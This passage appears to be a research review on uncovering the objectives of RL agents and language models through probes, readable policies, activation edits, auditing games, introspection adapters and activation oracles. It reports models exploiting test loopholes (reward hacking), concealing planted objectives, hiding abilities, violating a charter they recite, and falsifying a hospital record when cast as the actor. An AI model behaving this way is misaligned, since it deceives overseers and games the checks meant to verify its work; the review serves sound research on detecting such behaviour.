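The corner, the unintended part of the objective, remains the least understood. Mini and colleagues found channels for the cheese, which the designers had rewarded, but they had only a vector for the corner, and removing it made no difference. They already knew from earlier work that both places mattered, so inspecting the network added detail to an objective that the agent's behaviour had already revealed.

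#### A later look at the same kind of agent

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same family. When they viewed the first layer's channels one at a time, they saw walls, paths and corners, but nothing specific to the cheese. In the next layer they examined, several channels picked out the mouse, but none picked out the cheese. They wondered whether the network ignored the cheese because its position had varied so little in training.

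Their own later analysis suggests otherwise, because the cheese did stand out when they grouped the first layer's pixels by value across all the channels. The cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found are also much deeper in the network. Failing to find a feature in one layer, or in any single channel, is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

Trim and Grayston also used saliency maps. With the cheese at the bottom left, the map mainly highlighted the top right, and the agent's probability of moving right, away from the cheese, was 69%. One hypothesis was that the corner was a subgoal, a place the agent visits on its way to the cheese. They tested this by starting the agent in the corner, where the hypothesis predicted that it would move left, toward the cheese. The probability of moving left was below 10%, and that of moving down was about 51%. This counted against the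 subgoal hypothesis, which a saliency map alone could not have ruled out. They tried only a few mazes and did not change any activations.

### Agents built to be readable

Researchers can avoid much of this investigation by training an agent whose policy people can read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is there lava ahead?", that ends in an action. Researchers usually train a neural network and then fit a tree to its choices. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) instead train the tree directly, using a method called SYMPOL.

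The difficulty is that training adjusts a policy in small steps, whereas a test in a tree flips abruptly from no to yes. SYMPOL computes each test as

test = round(σ(x − t))

where x is a feature of the situation, t is a threshold, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. The result is 1 if x is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The rounded value has no useful slope, so during training the algorithm uses the slope of σ and ignores the rounding. The actor is therefore an ordinary decision tree throughout training. The critic remains a neural network, which does no harm to the explanation because it doesn't choose the actions.

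Trees fitted afterwards often perform worse than the networks they imitate. In a pendulum-balancing task, the network scored −191 and the fitted trees scored −1,251 and −854, while SYMPOL's tree scored −323. A tree that behaves so differently from the network can't be a faithful explanation of it.

#### The DistShift tree

Marton and colleagues looked for goal misgeneralization in DistShift, a gridworld where the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL's agent solved the task consistently. But its tree showed that it had essentially learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall. From the fixed starting position, this was enough to bring it to the goal.

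The researchers concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the intended task. They then moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and both this agent and agents with ordinary networks got stuck. After they retrained the agent on randomized levels, it solved them, and its new tree included tests for the goal square.

The original tree supports a stronger inference than a failed probe does. If no test in a tree refers to the goal square, then seeing the goal can't affect the agent's moves. If a probe fails to find the goal in a network, the goal could still affect the moves, because the information could be somewhere that nobody has looked.

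However, the tree doesn't reveal a different goal, because "keep an empty space on the left" describes how to move but not where to go, like the rule "always step right" in the corridor. The agent also got stuck in the test instead of competently reaching some other place. Under the definition of goal misgeneralization that requires competence, this looks more like a memorized route, although Marton and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization. The retrained tree is also a fixed rule, but its moves depend on where the goal is, so "reach the goal" helps predict what it will do on new levels.

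A tree fitted to a network would be less reliable here, even if it scored as well as the network. In DistShift, the fitted trees and the network both earned about 0.95, but the trees might still predict the wrong moves on new levels.

Trees are readable, but they can't yet handle every task. In Lunar Lander, SYMPOL scored −57, while the neural network scored 241. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) also notes that tree-based models have serious limitations with images and text.

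#### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, handle images by dividing the policy into stages. One stage turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. The next calculates relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. The last chooses an action from these relations, using a small network that is later replaced by a decision tree fitted to it. This design is a *concept bottleneck*, because everything that affects the action must pass through concepts that people defined. In nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary networks or better. In the main experiments, a program read the objects from the game's memory, so the agents didn't have to recognize them.

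The Pong agent's tree made it easy to see that the agent based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, with a correlation of 0.996 between their heights over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

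When the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary networks also fell to that level. Their importance maps had not revealed the problem, because such a map can show that the ball matters without showing how the agent uses it. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

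If a proxy is missing from the components of a reward decomposition, its value can still appear under another name, but an agent can respond to an object missing from the concept bottleneck only through listed objects that correlate with it. The designer's choice of concepts therefore limits the agent as well as the explanation, and can make the agent less capable. Delfosse and colleagues note, for example, that their concepts don't cover the maze in Ms. Pacman.

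The tree doesn't show whether the Pong agent had a wrong goal or only a faulty way of locating the ball. Both descriptions fit the same rule, and under both, the agent should fail in the same way when the opponent is hidden. The rule is enough to predict the agent's moves, so it makes little practical difference which description we choose.

### Finding the goal in a language model

Most language models are too large to read as trees, so researchers rely on probes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a gridworld written as text. They told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, one move at a time.

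The main probe predicted what was in a square from the square's coordinates and the activations from just before the model began to reason. It was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler probe that could only weigh and add activations was right 39.1% of the time on the same grids, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form. The main probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

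Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's next ten moves, all at once so that the decoder couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones. The first move was correct 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. Before reasoning, the first five moves were all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The activations therefore contained some information about a route, but seldom enough to recover all of it. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards.

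The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from pursuing a different goal. But more of the model's moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map is an imperfect record of whatever the model used to choose them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is reducing an imprecise goal location to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, though this would tend to happen anyway because each move then has more ways to count as correct.

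#### Decoding the goal without changing the move

Their interventions showed that information can be decodable from a model's activations yet have little causal effect on its behavior. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying from a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even when they targeted the squares that differed. Copying from all the layers at once did change it when they copied at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

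The model usually reaches the goal, so the goal's position must affect its moves somehow. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers. The successful intervention doesn't show more precisely where it is, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid.

A more basic limit of these probes is that the prompt contains the goal's position, so decoding it shows that the model has taken in its instructions, not that training gave it an objective of its own. Evidence of something like a learned objective came from the model's behaviour. In some grids, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the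 key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The map probe couldn't have revealed this attraction to keys because it could label a square only as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding. A sparse autoencoder, like the one that split a recovered reward into features, doesn't need a preset list of labels, but someone still has to work out what each feature means and whether it affects behaviour.

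*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that existing work of this kind on language-model agents covers only toy environments or static settings, and that the mechanisms behind failures in realistic environments are largely unknown.

### Editing the network and moving the goal

Researchers can catch more mistakes by combining two methods, since each can correct errors that the other would miss. They can intervene on one set of activations to see what it does, and they can observe how the whole agent behaves in an environment where the candidate objectives would lead to different actions.

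Suppose the corridor network has two activations for the coin's direction, each with a weight of 1.5, and a weight of 1 on the right end. With the coin on the right, the total is 4, as before. A researcher who finds only one of the coin activations and flips it lowers the total to 1 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 1. The agent still steps right with a probability of 0.731, so the coin seems to matter only a little. Moving the coin to the left, however, flips both activations, which lowers the total to 1 − 3 = −2 and the probability to 0.119. The researcher can tell from this difference that the edit missed something. Mini and colleagues made the same comparison and found that real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than their edits did.

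Moving the coin without looking inside the network would show that this agent follows the coin, but not how it would weigh the coin against the right end on a level with a different layout. The researcher can edit the activations separately to measure how much each one influences the agent's choice, then use those measurements to predict its choice on a new level. If the prediction fails, either the list of activations is incomplete or their influence depends on the situation, as it seemed to in the maze agent.

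Researchers also need environments that separate the candidate features to identify what an activation represents. If the coin is always beside the end wall, a probe can't show whether an activation tracks the coin or the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary could supply levels where the two are in different places.

#### Probing for plans

A probe is more informative about an objective if it predicts what the agent plans to do, not just what is on the screen. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) developed such probes for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game.

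For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any. The answer depends on the agent's future moves, so the probe can't get it just by identifying objects. To check that the probe wasn't solving the puzzle itself, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board alone, and it did much worse. The predicted directions tended to form connected paths from boxes to particular targets. In one level, the agent's plan first followed a shorter route that wouldn't work, then switched to a longer one. The researchers could also steer the agent by changing plans inside the network.

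Researchers could apply the same three steps to an agent they suspect of pursuing a proxy goal. In a maze with the cheese away from the corner, a probe could show where the planned route ended before the agent moved. Editing the plan would test whether the agent was following it, and repeating this with the cheese in different places would show whether the plans always ended at the cheese, always ended in the corner, or varied between the two. The Sokoban agent was solving the kind of puzzle it had trained on, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on an agent that has learned the wrong goal.

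### Before the behaviour changes

The DistShift tree exposed a fault before any test level did, but only because the policy was small enough to read. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an early sign of trouble in language models they trained to write programs. Here the fault was in the reward, which was the share of tests a program passed from an incomplete set with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer. To measure whether the program actually worked, they used a complete set of tests that was not used in training.

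The models' pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. Their pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, as they increasingly exploited the loopholes. At several points along the way, Beigi and colleagues showed a model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might get around the tests. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The scores rose before hacking became common, first for judging correctness, then for predicting the test results and finally for finding loopholes. Models that scored highly while they still hacked little tended to hack a lot later.

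The researchers also looked for these abilities in the activations. For each ability, they calculated a direction

v = (average activations for high-scoring answers) − (average activations for low-scoring answers)

using activations from just before the model answered. They could then remove some or all of this direction from the activations h while the model worked:

h′ = h − α · (v · h / ‖v‖²) · v

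With α = 1, h has no component left along v. Removing the directions for all three abilities reduced hacking and left most of the models' programming ability intact, so the directions seem to have some causal role.

The researchers found an ability, not necessarily a goal. They point out that a model can use its knowledge of what the tests check to satisfy both the tests and the task. They also knew the loopholes in advance, which made it easier to write the questions. The activation directions helped show what was driving the hacking, but the score that predicted it came from the models' answers. The scores for those answers also determined which activations went into each direction, so both results depend on how well the models answered questions about their own situation.

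## Asking language models what they learned

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model can answer questions about what it is trying to do, but training also shapes its answers. Some of the text that developers train a model on describes how the model is supposed to behave, and the model can learn to repeat that description without learning to act on it. Its account of its own goals may then match the designer's specification because the designer supplied the wording, just as the designer chose the label "coin" for a reward bar.

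### Reciting a rule and following it

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of this, set in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. A charter bases each assignment on the crews' qualifications and how much work they have already had, and it never mentions cost. The rival motive is to choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives.

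When the two motives called for different crews, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. That model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, the two models showed about equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to state a preference for following the rules over making a profit.

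Suppose an observer has one of these two models and doesn't know which. Bayes' rule gives the value of any piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | first model) / P(evidence | second model)

If the model follows the charter in a single test case, the odds that it is the first model go up by a factor of 0.90/0.13, or about 7. If it claims to prefer the rules, the factor is close to 1, so the observer learns almost nothing.

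The researchers also tried reinforcement learning in place of example assignments, using a different model that reasons in writing before it answers. This model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. They ran most conditions only once, and they expect that AI companies have better methods for this kind of training.

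### What models call right and what they choose

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models' ratings of values with their choices. Ten models answered a standard questionnaire about values such as security and benevolence, then 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on dilemmas from Reddit. The importance a model gave each value in the questionnaire correlated only weakly with how often it chose that value in the dilemmas (0.32 on average). The correlation for 47 people was 0.41, so people show this gap too.

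A low correlation could also mean that the questionnaire is a poor measure. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the correlation depends heavily on how researchers ask. When Llama-3.1-405B had to name the more important of two values every time, its ranking of the values correlated at about 0.2 with its choices in dilemmas. When it could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended, and the researchers kept only its definite answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed those two answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of the 24 models tested, because they seldom made a definite choice.

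The most convincing comparison uses individual decisions rather than general values. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) presents 248 scenarios in which doing the wrong thing is tempting. In one, Dana records waiting times at a hospital that will receive a bonus, and keep three jobs including Dana's, if the average is below 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest entry when asked in the third person what Dana should do, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when told that it was Dana.

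Across the scenarios that passed a screening, about one time in five the model took the action it had judged wrong. The model reasoned before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter, so some of this gap between judgment and action might come from acting without reasoning first. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson repeated every scenario without the temptation, and the gap was smaller even though the model still had to answer with a letter. The gap also depends on how the developer trained the model after pretraining. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B has it, but the test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained weights.

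A judgement about what Dana should do is not quite a report of the model's own goal. Still, someone who explained these models' behaviour by the principles they endorse would get a substantial share of their choices wrong, and could not know in advance which models this applied to.

### Planting an objective to test the answers

One response is to train models to report more honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then correctly states whether its answer was true. They then gave it long tasks, some with a secret instruction such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and asked whether it had a hidden objective. Its answers distinguished runs with a secret instruction from runs without one with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The original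 model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0.

In this experiment, however, the model's prompt contained the objective. Li and colleagues note that the model reported its instructions whether or not it had followed them. A learned objective is stored in the network's weights, not in text the model can read. To test reports about such objectives, researchers need models that they have trained to have a known objective.

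In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during RLHF, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. An exercise like this needs skilled people and works only once with each team, because afterwards the team knows the answer.

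*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a repeatable test made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the models using example conversations and in the other half using documents describing it. They also trained every model not to admit the behaviour when asked. An investigator, itself a language model, questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

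The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, a helper model writes the openings of many texts, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text outside the usual chat format. The models' training affected success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against admitting what they had learned.

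These rates are a poor measure of false reports, because an audit can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. One tool made false reports worse. It adds a vector to the model's activations that is meant to make the model more honest, but models with the added vector often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

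The best tool, which has a model continue plain text, may also succeed simply because the model reproduces the documents it trained on. The tool worked in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents, and it helped much less with the others. Reproducing the documents counts as success in AuditBench because they describe what the model does, but the documents used to train Baines and colleagues' second model described a charter that the model no longer followed.

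### Introspection adapters

A more direct approach is to train a model to describe whatever fine-tuning has taught it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) first made many models with known behaviours. For each one, they typically instructed a base model M in its prompt to behave in a certain way, such as downplaying fire safety risks, and kept the answers that showed the behaviour. They then fine-tuned a copy of M on those answers without the instruction, so the copy had to learn the behaviour from examples. The fine-tuning is stored as a small set of extra weights, Δᵢ, that can be added to M. They made 682 such models in eight categories, and trained the adapter used in most of their tests on six of those categories.

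The introspection adapter, A, is one more small set of weights, which the researchers add to every model in turn. They ask each model a general question x, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, and train A to make the correct description y more probable:

loss(A) = −average of log p(y | x, with weights M + Δᵢ + A)

Only A changes during this training. The questions don't reveal which behaviour a model has, so the adapter can describe each model correctly only if its answer depends on Δᵢ. In a second stage, the researchers collect the adapter's answers for models it hasn't trained on, have another language model score their accuracy, and train the adapter to make accurate answers more likely.

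The adapter can also lower its loss without using Δᵢ, by guessing behaviours that are common in its training set. Shenoy and colleagues report that it tends to do this when a model has none of the behaviours it was trained to report. The mix of behaviours in the training set also affects how often its reports are correct. In one comparison, adding a category of harmless models to the training set lowered its accuracy in describing AuditBench's behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it had become more likely to guess harmless behaviour.

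The more important tests used models that other researchers had built in other ways.

| Models tested | Result with the adapter |
|---|---|
| AuditBench's 56 models | At least one correct description for 50 of them |
| Nine models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in code | Correct description among the top five in 57.8% of attempts |
| A copy of Marks and colleagues' model | 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter |
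| Two models trained to hide some of their abilities | Some form of hiding abilities reported in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models |

AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of audits when it used the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's advantage may be very small.

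In the last row of the table, an answer about hidden abilities is about twice as likely to come from a model that hides them than from one that doesn't (33.0/15.8 = 2.1). If one model in ten hides its abilities, one such answer raises the probability that the model is hiding them from 10% to about 19%. That is a reason to investigate further, and an improvement on the ten methods that had failed to identify these models reliably, but it is far from enough to conclude that the model hides its abilities.

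The result for the copy of Marks and colleagues' model matters most for explaining an objective. The adapter described many of the model's separate habits, but in 100 answers it never stated the objective behind them, which was to score well with reward models. The habits are useful to know about. But someone who had only a list of them could not predict what the model would do when it encountered a bias that wasn't on the list. (One of the 16 behaviours the adapter reported was in fact a bias that the researchers had not trained the model to exploit.)

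### Asking a second model to read the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Where a probe predicts one fact that the researcher chose beforehand, an oracle accepts any question in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the target model on a prompt and record an activation vector v from one of its middle layers. They give the oracle a question with a placeholder in it, and add v to the oracle's own activations h at that position:

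h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h keeps only the direction of v and gives the oracle an input of a size it normally processes. The oracle trains on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about the target model's instructions, classifies the text the target was processing, or predicts the words that came before or after.

In one of the four main tests, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In AuditBench, the investigator identified a model that was sceptical of AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle's help, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

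A correct answer doesn't always show that the oracle has found something in the model's internal state, because the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). If a model has just described its good intentions, the oracle could report good intentions based on that text alone. The secret-word test rules this out because the word never appears in the text.

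Oracles also give an answer when they can't identify the right one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares how well several measures of confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using four oracles and 6,000 secret-word questions for each. One measure is the number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is. Another is how often the most common answer appears when the same question is asked twenty times. A third uses the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 possible words when given them as a list. The AUC in the table shows how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

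| Oracle | Correct, answering freely | Correct, given the list | AUC, written number | AUC, agreement over 20 answers | AUC, given the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence number an oracle writes is useless, since the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time although it was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. Agreement over repeated answers is a much better guide to whether an answer is right. Using a list of candidate words works best, because an oracle that answers freely often writes something generic, such as "secret" or "password", even when it has information about the right word.

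An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidate objectives, and Torrielli and colleagues describe this as both the hardest case and the most important one. Drawing up a list from the designer's intentions would bring back the problem with multiple-choice surveys of people. If the options for a CoinRun agent were "coin", "enemies" and "survival", an oracle could be very confident in "coin" only because "right end" was missing.

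### Whether a correct report requires self-knowledge

Some researchers have argued that language models can already observe their own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for this. First, the model needs what they call privileged access, meaning that its report about itself depends on something inside it that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second, the model has to represent its own state as a state, for example by representing that its answer was a guess. They re-examined well-known experiments and concluded that the evidence doesn't show that models meet these conditions.

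In one kind of experiment, introduced by Li Ji-An and colleagues in 2025, researchers sort sentences into two groups by the activations they produce in a model. They give the model some labeled examples and then have it label new sentences. Models do this better than chance, but that may not show that they have access to their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier does just as well using only the input, before the model has processed it. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

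In another kind of experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude models sometimes did, and they rarely reported one when there was none. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open-weight models and added a third condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too, and they failed to distinguish it from real injection even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. Their reports may mean only that something is unusual.

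To explain an agent's objective, we need the first condition much more than the second. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network is too high. The rule has no self-knowledge, but its message could be perfectly reliable. A model's report of an objective can be useful in the same way if it appears when the model has that objective and not otherwise.

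There is good reason to think introspection adapters meet the first condition. Every model gets the same general questions, so a description that fits only one model has to come from that model's weights. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in a strict sense. The adapter might, for instance, lead the model to work out how it would respond to typical requests and then describe that. The description would be accurate for typical requests, but a proxy and the intended goal usually agree in those situations. A CoinRun agent that could describe its typical behaviour would truthfully answer that it collects the coin.

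### From planted behaviours to unplanned objectives

Success on planted behaviours probably overstates how well these methods would work on an objective that nobody planned. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of its representations, whereas an objective that develops over a long training run may be more spread out. Planted behaviours also start from a description in words, which the researchers use to write the documents, generate the example conversations and mark the reports. An objective learned from rewards may not correspond to any short phrase. Brown and Young, for example, could describe the maze agents' preferences only as a list of scores.

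Shenoy and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to the unplanned case. An adapter normally describes what fine-tuning added to a base model, but an unplanned objective could already be present in the model the auditor starts from. They used two AuditBench models as base models and trained an adapter on each without teaching it to report the planted behaviour. The adapters described the planted behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers. When fine-tuning added the same behaviours afterwards, the rates were 22% and 26%. The models never described these behaviours without an adapter, so 8% is still informative, but an auditor would have to pick out the correct answers from many false ones.

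Mishra and colleagues' small language models would make a better test. They learned to choose option A because the correct answer was always A in training. Nobody described or demonstrated that habit as a behaviour to learn, and the same models trained on shuffled questions provide a comparison. Researchers could build an adapter for the base model, leaving out similar habits such as always buying the cheapest home, and check whether it reports a preference for option A more often for the models trained with A always correct than for those trained on shuffled questions.

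Baines and colleagues' two dispatchers would test whether an adapter or an oracle detects more than what a model has read. Both dispatchers trained on the same 190 million tokens about the charter, so a method that detects only what a model has read would report the charter for both. A method's answers would differ between the two only if they depended on what drives each model's choices.
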